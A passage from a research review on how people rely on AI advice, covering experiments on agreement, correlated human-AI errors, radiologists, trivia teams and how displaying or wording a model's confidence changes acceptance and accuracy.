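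*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which agreeing with the AI more helped people overall, even though they did not get better at spotting bad advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Everyone saw its overall advice, and some people also saw separate advice based on each type of input, an explanation, or both. People relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of decisions with the overall advice alone and in 66.9% with both additions. For each percentage point increase in how often they followed right advice, they overrode wrong advice about 0.88 points less often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, that drop would have had to reach 3 points to cancel out the gain.

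The same shift would do harm in a group of cases where the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. A model with a good overall record can have such groups, and they are likely to be those where its confidence is low.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

A person and a model who look at the same blurred image will probably not make independent errors. Suppose both are wrong in an extra share $k$ of cases, beyond what independence would produce. The cases in which only the AI is right and those in which only the person is right then both shrink by $k$:

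$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h) - k}{a(1-h) + h(1-a) - 2k}$$

Subtracting the same amount from both groups increases the relative lead of the larger one. For the cases that are hard for both, a $k$ of 0.10 raises the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement from 0.60 to 0.68, while disagreements fall from 48.5% of cases to 28.5%. Correlated errors therefore make it a better idea, not a worse one, to follow the more accurate side in a disagreement. (With more than two options this is less tidy, because both can be wrong in different ways.)

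When a person and an AI tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors are independent, they are right 69% of the time when they agree on one of these hard cases. With $k$ at 0.10, they agree more often but are right only 64% of the time when they do. Someone who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will therefore be too confident when it agrees with them.

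Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of this mistake among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. Some readings came with an AI's probabilities, and some with the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

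The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They paid attention to it: having its prediction reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve. The average concealed opposite effects, depending on how certain the AI was:

- When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its help brought the radiologists closer to the expert opinion.
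- When its probability was in the middle range, so that it was far from sure either way, its help made them less accurate, and they made more wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up.

The AI's help also improved readings when the radiologists had been unsure without it, but made readings worse when the radiologists had been confident that nothing was wrong. So their own doubt was a fairly good guide to when they needed help.

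These radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, so its uncertainty was shown, and the result is not an example of people accepting advice because they don't know that it is weak. Agarwal and colleagues explain it by how the radiologists combined the two opinions. They describe a radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction as

$$\text{new log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{old log-odds}$$

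where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A perfect reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI added to their own reading. In the model that fitted best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, and the radiologists counted the AI's whole prediction as new evidence, as if it had nothing to do with what they had seen themselves.

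For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30%. If the AI's prediction is based only on that shadow, it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will see it as support for an abnormality, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, they would move to about 40%. In the real data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, although the best use of both opinions would have lowered them.

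According to this explanation, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight in general, but it still misled them because they counted the same evidence twice. Double counting can push a belief in the wrong direction, whereas too little weight can only reduce the benefit of good evidence. The researchers did not preregister the model, and other explanations may fit the data as well. The finding that uncertain predictions did harm doesn't depend on the model, though, and it held when they left out patients on whom the five experts had no clear view.

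Agreement also caused many of the mistakes in the trivia tournaments. Each team of up to three people first answered a question on its own, then saw two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Underreliance occurred in 3.9% of the cases where a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer. Overreliance was rarer, occurring in 1.7% of the cases where the team was right at first.

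| Gor and colleagues | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Team confident in its first answer | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| An AI agreed with the first answer | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with it | 2.0% | 12.9% |

As the self-doubt view predicts, teams kept wrong answers when they were confident and gave up correct ones when they were unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a similar pattern on long reading questions, where people seem to have overridden correct suggestions after forming a strong opinion on a first reading.

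The effect of agreement was larger. The 64.5% comes from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, but those cases account for about 20 of the roughly 39 missed opportunities. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be too harsh, because teams also almost never abandoned a right answer when an AI agreed with it. Keeping any answer that an AI supports looks like a bad rule if one examines only the cases in which the answer was wrong. Whether it is a good rule depends on how often the team and the AI make the same mistake, which the players had little way of knowing.

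### More acceptance of worse advice

The clearest example of people using an AI more when its advice is worse is a data exploration experiment in *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024). Participants had ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social media posts from a fictional city for signs of an epidemic, tagging posts that mentioned illness. After the first three tags, an AI highlighted ten posts it predicted would be relevant, and it updated the selection after each new tag. About 36% of the posts were about illness in the easy version, compared with about 9% in the hard one.

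Of the 392 people analyzed, 307 had the AI's help. These 307 used a suggestion in 50% of the available rounds in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, where the AI's suggestions were significantly less accurate. The share of accepted suggestions that had nothing to do with illness also rose, from 1.45% to 2.97%. Half of the groups saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion, but this made no detectable difference.

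The 7-point rise in use is small and only just significant (p = 0.039). It may also overstate the rise in acceptance, because "using" a suggestion included rejecting it by marking it as irrelevant. If people marked more suggestions as irrelevant because the suggestions were poorer, use would have risen even if acceptance had not.

The doubling in overreliance doesn't show that people became less careful, because Ha and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant. If a model makes twice as many irrelevant suggestions and people check them just as well as before, this share will roughly double. It stayed low in both versions, probably because people could easily check a suggestion by pointing at it to read the whole post.

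Using the AI more in the hard version may have been the right response. The AI's suggestions were worse there, but relevant posts were also four times rarer, and people without the AI found fewer of them (a median of 50 tags, against 70 in the easy version). By the test of relative accuracy, people should use the suggestions more if the added difficulty hurt their own searching more than it hurt the AI's suggestions, and the published comparison doesn't settle whether it did. People seem to have noticed that the AI was worse, because they reported slightly less trust in it in the hard version even though they used it more.

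In that experiment people could at least read each post. When people have no way of checking, they can accept almost everything. About half of the time, the trivia teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. This helped them, because the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

Similar behaviour had bad results in five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers made the questions hard for both people and the model by choosing details that people would struggle to remember and that a language model was unlikely to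 have read about. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

Without the AI, participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions. When they could ask the AI, they declined only 6%. In a close replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and with no money at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

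Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Because accuracy fell, some people must have given up right answers that they had or would have reached by themselves, not just replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses. Their average confidence also rose with the AI, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, in the one experiment that measured it.

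In the groups with no money at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than a blank, so people had nothing to lose by copying the AI. Other groups gained 10 cents per right answer and lost 10 cents per wrong one, which makes an answer worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of questions and got 16% right. People without it declined 41% and got 27% right. That works out at an average loss of about 6 cents a question with the AI and half a cent without it.

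With payments, people who had the AI asked it about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the payments' effect on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. People could be more careful when money was at stake, which fits the effort view, but they were still far more willing to answer than people without the AI.

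These experiments are good evidence that people often can't tell when an AI is unreliable on a question they can't answer themselves. They don't show that AI is usually unreliable on such questions, because the researchers picked questions the model failed on. Some stronger models they checked often got all but one of them right. Participants may have reasoned that an AI is generally more likely than they are to get an obscure fact right, which is true of many facts. The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that would often be an improvement.

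### When people use weak advice well

In other experiments, people were more selective. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Working alone, they were correct about 95% of the time on easy displays and just over half the time on hard ones. A computer aid was correct 70% of the time on both, and the researchers told the students so.

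The disagreement formula gives the aid an 11% chance of being right when it contradicts a student on an easy display and a 67% chance on a hard one. Students should therefore ignore it on easy displays and follow it on hard ones, and in the experiment with 162 students they largely did. They asked for the aid's answer on about 8% of easy displays and on 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. When they asked on an easy display and the aid was wrong, they often overruled it.

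On the hard displays, participants erred mainly by relying on the aid too little. They were right 61% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed it. In a later experiment, the researchers told half of the students that using the aid on the hard images could get them to 70%. This made no clear difference to how often they asked for it, and both groups fell about 5 to 7 points short. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and each request also took a second to load.

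Liang and colleagues show that people can learn where an imperfect aid is useful. But their aid was equally accurate on easy and hard displays, so it was the better judge whenever a display looked hard. A participant who knew nothing about the aid's weak spots would have done well by asking for help when unsure. If the aid's accuracy on the hard displays had fallen to 50%, the same participant would have asked just as often and gained nothing.

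The noisy-image experiment provides stronger evidence because the images that were hard for people were also hard for the AI. Its 132 participants each classified 256 images, 192 of them with an AI's help. Each participant had one of three versions of the AI, which on average performed worse than people, about as well, or better. The display shaded likely categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence, so participants could see how uncertain the AI was.

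All three versions of the AI improved people's accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than they were. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the results with a theoretical ceiling, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. No deliberate strategy could reach this ceiling, because that would require always knowing whom to believe. Yet participants came close to it at every combination of high and low confidence. On images that left people unsure, the AI was often wrong too, but people did far better than if they had always taken its top answer.

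This contradicts the idea that people inevitably accept a model's mistakes when a case is hard for both. The researchers suggest three reasons for the good results. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are struggling. Participants had to rate their confidence on every image, which may have made them think more. They also saw the right answer after each image, so they could learn how much to trust the AI at each shade of green.

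The display may also have helped in a way that an ordinary suggestion doesn't. If the AI rated "dog" and "bear" about equally likely, the display shaded both, and a person could often have worked out which was right by looking at the image again with only those two in mind. Choosing between two labels takes a different skill from deciding whether to accept a single answer. The experiment didn't record people's first answers on the images with AI help, so it can't show how often they switched.

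Feedback probably explains much of the difference between these results and those for the film questions, where people never found out while answering that the AI was wrong. The trivia players did find out, and when their two AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time in the earliest rounds and 75% in the best later rounds. They could also tell from a disagreement that at least one AI was wrong. Teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same right one, but switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even when one of them was right.

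People may also start with a useful suspicion that machines struggle with hard questions, which would explain the finding, cited by Anthis and colleagues, that errors on easy questions lower people's estimates of accuracy more than errors on hard ones. Applying this suspicion to new suggestions would mean giving less weight to advice on hard questions. The film experiments suggest that people often don't do this, perhaps because their own doubt in the moment is much stronger than a general belief about machines.

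Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist may never learn whether a faint shadow was disease, and is least likely to find out when both they and the AI declared the patient healthy, because nobody orders further tests. People can therefore learn much more from experience about the AI's errors in cases where they disagreed with it than about the mistakes they share with it.

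## Whether showing the model's confidence makes people choose better

If people accept weak advice because they can't tell it is weak, displaying the model's confidence should help. Someone who sees "90% sure" beside one suggestion and "55% sure" beside another could accept the first and think harder about the second. Supporters of displaying confidence expect this to make people's final answers more accurate. Sceptics think people will mostly just accept more suggestions when the displayed confidence is high and fewer when it is low, without choosing any better.

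In two experiments reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted people's income bracket from census data with a model's help. Those who saw the model's confidence accepted more of its suggestions when that confidence was high than when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) attributes this to users struggling with the same cases that the model was unsure about. When they stopped following the model, their own answers were no better than its suggestions.

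### What the user has to add

Take a model that is right on 70% of cases. It reports 90% confidence on half of them and 50% on the rest, and both figures are accurate. A user who accepts every suggestion is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the user accepts only the confident suggestions and decides the other half alone. If they are right on 60% of that half, the team's accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

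If they are right on only 50% of it, the team's accuracy stays at 70%, even though the user did what the display was meant to encourage. If they are right on only 40%, the team's accuracy falls to 65%, and the user would have done better to accept every suggestion.

The user doesn't have to be better than the model overall. Someone who is right on 60% of all cases is a worse judge than this model, yet the two together reach 75%. In general, the best a team can do by choosing between the two answers on the basis of the model's confidence is

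$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_c p_c \times \max(a_c,\, h_c)$$

where $p_c$ is the share of cases on which the model reports confidence $c$, $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on those cases and $h_c$ is the user's. If the model is at least as accurate as the user at every level of confidence, the user should always accept, and the display can't help.

The display also can't help if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this, called discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In 100 cases, the model in the example gives 70 right answers, 45 of them at 90% confidence, and 30 wrong answers, 5 of them at 90%. Its discrimination is therefore about 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

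A calibrated model that always reports 70% has a discrimination of only 0.5, so displaying its confidence doesn't help users choose which suggestions to accept. A model that reported 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 50% would be badly overconfident, but its discrimination would still be 0.74. Users who had learned that this model is right only half the time when it reports 80% could do as well with it as with the calibrated model that reports 90% and 50%.

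### Changing how well confidence picks out errors

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of discrimination directly. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and chose which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and could change their own. They learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds. Each person worked with one of five AIs:

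| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence carried no information, people were about as accurate as if they had always followed the AI. When confidence almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they were 11 points more accurate than if they had always followed the AI's suggestions. The AI in the last row was wrong almost half the time, but it helped people reach the same accuracy as the best of the others because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it.

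This is the strongest evidence that people can use displayed confidence to choose which AI suggestions to accept, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every display had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so the rounds on which the AI was unsure were probably no harder for people than the rest, unlike in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's study. People also had 100 chances to learn from feedback what the AI's numbers meant.

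Few real models discriminate this well. Poelitz and colleagues tested several measures of an AI's confidence that it had picked the puzzle piece a person described, and the best had a discrimination of 0.65. In the dot experiment, raising discrimination from 0.50 to 0.76 was associated with a gain of only about 2 points, so a typical model's confidence may help less than the experiment's main result suggests. Poelitz and colleagues also found that warnings helped people reject wrong answers when they appeared on all of those answers and no others, but warnings based on the AI's own weak signal could do more harm than good.

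### When confidence points the wrong way

A model can also be confident when it is wrong and hesitant when it is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After choosing an answer, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

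On eight puzzles, right suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. These suggestions raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points (0 to 4). The suggestions on the other five puzzles were labelled medium confidence.

The researchers call the two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the sets differ mainly in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones. In the first set, every right suggestion has higher confidence than every wrong one. The second set reverses this order, which is far worse than the mild overconfidence that "miscalibrated" usually means.

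The misleading labels led people both to reject right suggestions and to accept wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues measured underreliance among people who started with a wrong answer and then saw a right suggestion. On their index, 1 means these people were equally likely to end up wrong or right. The index was 0.54 when the suggestion had high confidence and 6.29 when it had low confidence. A similar index of overreliance, for people who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, was 0.14 when the suggestion had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence.

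Both figures for overreliance are below 1, so people with the right answer usually kept it, even when a confident AI disagreed. Low-confidence labels on correct AI answers misled people more. This makes sense for hard puzzles, where most people start out wrong and need a reason to switch.

The labels may not explain all of the large gap between 20 and 2 points. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed. The experiment also had no group that saw the suggestions without confidence labels, so it shows that good labels are much better than misleading ones, but not whether either is better than none.

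People had only a slight sense of which confidence labels to believe. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated suggestions with fitting labels 2.21 and those with misleading labels 2.09. The difference was much larger between suggestions labeled high confidence, which they rated 2.48, and those labeled low confidence, which they rated 1.87.

### Confidence scores from real models

Two experiments compared people who saw an image classifier's actual confidence with people who didn't. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people tried to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels each time. After a first attempt, everyone saw the labels ranked by an AI. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, as a percentage and a coloured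 bar.

| | All images | Plants | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first answers | 36% | 27% | 48% |
| Final answers, ranking only | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| Final answers, ranking and probabilities | 57% | 53% | 63% |
| AI's top label | 59% | 58% | 62% |

The probabilities clearly improved accuracy, but this may be because people took the AI's top label more often, not because they chose more selectively. People who saw only the ranking would have done better by taking the top label every time, so anything that made them take it more often would have helped. The scores fit this explanation because they rose towards the AI's own accuracy without passing it overall, and varied less from person to person (a standard deviation of 5 points with the probabilities and 9 without).

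Animals may be an exception. People knew more about them than about plants, and when shown the probabilities they scored 63%, against 62% for the AI. A one-point difference on 13 images doesn't show that people improved on the AI's accuracy, but the worked example predicts that they would here.

The probabilities didn't make people significantly more confident, although accuracy rose. Participants who said they knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities, which Subramanian and colleagues consider appropriate. They suggest that people with little knowledge treat the AI as an expert, while others treat it as a second opinion.

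*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* reports a less encouraging result for skin cancer screening. Its 50 participants, none with medical training in the subject, judged whether each of 15 photographs showed cancer or a harmless mole, then saw an AI's answer. One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a recalibrated percentage. Recalibration lowered the average confidence from 88% to 80%, the model's accuracy on the 15 cases.

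People in these three groups did not switch more often when the model was more confident, so recalibrating the percentage had no detectable benefit. People in a fourth group, which saw the calibrated figures as frequencies, did switch more often when the model was more confident. With 12 or 13 people and about 100 disagreements in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Even if people had paid attention to the percentages, recalibration might not have helped them choose. It usually rescales a model's scores but mostly keeps their order, so it can fix calibration without improving discrimination. In one of its three mistakes, the model called a cancer harmless with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had correctly identified the cancer at first. In another, it was 82% confident that a harmless mole was cancer, although 74% of participants had initially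 got that case right.

In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's study, users could not improve on the model's answers where it was unsure. The cancer-screening participants could correct some of the model's mistakes, including some where it was confident. A team that followed the model's confidence would have lost those right answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 53% alone to 67% with the model, still well below the model's own 80%.

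### Resisting confident accusations

People can even seem to move away from an AI's judgement as the AI becomes more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people saw short accounts of events such as car accidents, about half of them lies. An AI's judgement appeared beside each account on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful", with positions near the ends indicating high confidence. The researchers told participants that the AI was either 54% or 89% accurate. Participants gave their own judgement on an identical slider.

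People's judgements differed more from the AI's when it was more confident, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. On a 100-point scale, people rated statements classified as lies about 19 points more truthful than the AI did, on average, and statements classified as true about 5 points less truthful. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty unless they have a strong reason not to, and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also differed from it more, although earlier research has found that people detect lies barely better than chance.

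But distance from the AI's rating is a poor measure of resistance to its advice. On a scale where 0 is a certain lie and 100 a certain truth, someone who ignored the AI and rated every statement 60 would be 15 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a confident one at 5. Someone who would have answered 80 but moved to 60 because of the accusation would be just as far away. Participants gave no judgement before seeing the AI's, so nobody knows how far the advice moved them. The results show that people didn't fully adopt the AI's confident accusations, which is less surprising than if the accusations had pushed them the other way.

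The AI's very confident judgements were also no more likely to be right than its hesitant ones, because the researchers assigned confidence levels at random. Ignoring confidence therefore did not make participants' choices worse.

They would have done much better if they had followed the accurate AI more often. With its help, they rated a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Since people are so bad at detecting lies, they should nearly always accept the suggestion of an AI that is right 89% of the time. Li and Steyvers make the same point with their mathematical model, in which only the AI's accuracy matters, not its discrimination, if the user is just guessing.

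### The case for exaggerating confidence

If people don't follow good advice often enough, making it sound more confident might help them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the painting, city, sarcasm and census tasks from Vodrahalli's earlier study. The advice was again an average of previous participants' answers and was roughly calibrated. Depending on the task, it was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%.

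Overstating the AI's confidence can help people choose better if they are too reluctant to switch to its answer. Suppose someone switches only if the AI is more than 10 points surer than they are. They are 65% sure of their answer, and the AI is 72% sure of a different one. They should switch, but they won't, because the AI is only 7 points surer. If the display said 80% instead, they would switch and be right more often.

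The researchers trained a model on thousands of earlier responses to predict how people would react to advice. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate. The resulting distortion kept the recommended answer but raised the confidence and set a high minimum for it, so even weak advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

In the main experiment, which had 50 American participants per task, people who saw the exaggerated confidence figures improved more than those who saw the original ones on nearly all the tasks. The gains were largest for paintings and city photographs, where the advice was most accurate. The researchers repeated those two tasks in the United Kingdom, and the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they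 combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

This experiment is good evidence for the sceptics' description of what confidence does, but not for their pessimism. Exaggerating the adviser's confidence made people more willing to follow the advice in general. This helped because the adviser was more accurate than they were, and it helped most when the adviser was most accurate. In the researchers' simulations, the expected gain was 3.1 points with advice that was 85% accurate, but only 0.7 points with advice that was 75% accurate.

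Fregosi and colleagues object that misleading confidence increases both overreliance and underreliance, which could be dangerous in medicine and other high-stakes work. But their experiment is only indirect evidence against exaggerating confidence, because their misleading labels reversed the order of confidence, while Vodrahalli and colleagues raised all confidence levels without changing their order.

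Exaggerating the model's confidence helps only people who underuse advice. Suppose someone already sensibly compares the model's confidence with their own, and is 65% sure of their own answer. They should reject a suggestion with a 60% chance of being right, but if the display shows 70%, they will accept it and do worse. A designer can't know in advance which kind of user will see the number. Users can't correct for the exaggeration unless someone tells them about it, and it may then stop helping those who underuse advice.

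Experience with the model might also undo the effect. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022) that a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but that the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Vodrahalli's participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice that the adviser was less reliable than it looked. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

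### When people's own confidence follows the model's

To choose well between two answers, a user has to compare the model's confidence with their own. That becomes harder if seeing the model's confidence changes how sure they feel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *As Confidence Aligns*. Their 270 participants predicted incomes from census data, a task similar to the one Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used. Each made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

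People's average confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. This effect weakened but persisted in the last 40 predictions, which they made without the AI. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised them, had an equal say or made the decision while they watched. Their accuracy without help stayed at about 64%, so they had not become more confident by getting better at the task.

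Most participants (201 of 270) were already too confident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their self-confidence less accurate. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, people with poorly calibrated self-confidence more often rejected its correct suggestions. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but their final accuracy was lower. The correlations were modest (0.34 for rejecting correct suggestions) and don't show that the shift in confidence caused the errors.

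Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so we can't tell whether seeing it caused people's own confidence to drift toward the AI's, or whether practice or having an AI present did. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so a general rise in confidence would also have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. This is some evidence that the AI's confidence had an effect, but people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

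Feedback reduced the drift. When participants learned after each question whether they had been right, their confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Together with the large gains in the dot experiment, this suggests that showing the model's confidence works better when people can check both that confidence and their own against the results.

### What would settle the dispute

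Most of these experiments can't show whether seeing the model's confidence made people accept suggestions more selectively or just changed how often they accepted them, because they changed several things at once or didn't include a group that couldn't see the confidence. Only the income, image-labelling and cancer-screening experiments compared shown with hidden confidence, and none of them varied how well that confidence distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers did vary this while holding accuracy constant, but calibration probably changed too, because confidence that varies from case to case can't be calibrated if accuracy doesn't vary with it.

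A better test would give everyone the same suggestions and change only the confidence numbers beside them. The 70%-accurate model from the worked example could appear in four versions. The table is based on a hypothetical user who is right on 60% of each half, can't tell which of their own answers are better, and chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be right, their own or the model's.

| Confidence shown on the two halves | Calibrated | Discrimination | Final accuracy if the user takes the numbers literally | Final accuracy once the user has learned what they mean |
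|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | Yes | 0.74 | 75% | 75% |
| 99% and 80% | No | 0.74 | 70% | 75% |
| 70% and 70% | Yes | 0.50 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% and 90% | No | 0.50 | 70% | 70% |

A fifth group would not see the model's confidence. To vary human skill too, researchers could train half of the participants on the kinds of cases where the model is unsure. If training raised people's accuracy on those cases from 50% to 60%, only the trained participants should benefit from the discriminating displays. Researchers could also give half of each group feedback to test whether people learn to interpret the overconfident numbers correctly.

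Final accuracy alone would not show whether the display helps people choose. Real users often follow a model less than they should, so a display that shows 90% confidence every time could raise their accuracy just by making them accept more suggestions. Researchers would need to record how often people switch to right suggestions and how often they switch to wrong ones. A display that only pushes people towards the model should raise both rates, while one that helps them choose should raise the first without raising the second.

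## How the form of an uncertainty signal changes what people do

Most experiments on displayed confidence put a number or a label beside the suggestion. Designers can also state the model's uncertainty in a sentence, colour the uncertain words or objects, or explain the source of the uncertainty. These choices affect how many suggestions people accept and how often they check them. Their effect on people's accuracy depends on which suggestions people stop accepting.

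Suppose a signal makes people agree less often with an AI on yes-or-no questions. Let $d_R$ be the drop in agreement on questions the AI gets right, $d_W$ the drop on questions it gets wrong, and $a$ the AI's accuracy. People's own accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,d_W - a\,d_R$$

If an uncertainty signal reduces agreement with the AI's right answers and its wrong answers by 10 percentage points each, people have become more cautious but no more selective. Their accuracy stays the same with an AI that is right half the time and falls by 6 points with one that is right 80% of the time. If agreement drops by 10 points only on the wrong answers, accuracy rises by 2 points even with the more accurate AI.

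### Doubt in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedging phrases affected 404 online workers. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the AI's eight answers were right.

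For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, impersonal doubt | AI, first-person doubt |
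|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Final answer was right | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with expressing no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant. Compared directly, the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, although the paper concludes that the precise wording matters. The wordings did differ in how much people wanted to use the system again, which people rated 2.91 out of 5 after first-person doubt and 3.36 after impersonal doubt.

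Impersonal doubt had the weaker effect overall but the stronger effect on the particular answers that carried it. In the group that saw impersonal doubt, agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 80% to 73%, which was not a significant difference.

One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. The first-person group was also more likely than the impersonal group to blame the system's limitations for its uncertainty (21% against 7%) and less likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question. This is speculative, because the researchers did not test whether hedges on some answers made people doubt the unhedged ones.

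Random warnings could help here partly because the AI was often wrong. They also led some people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People who search after a warning may still end up agreeing with a right answer that they would have rejected if they had only distrusted it.

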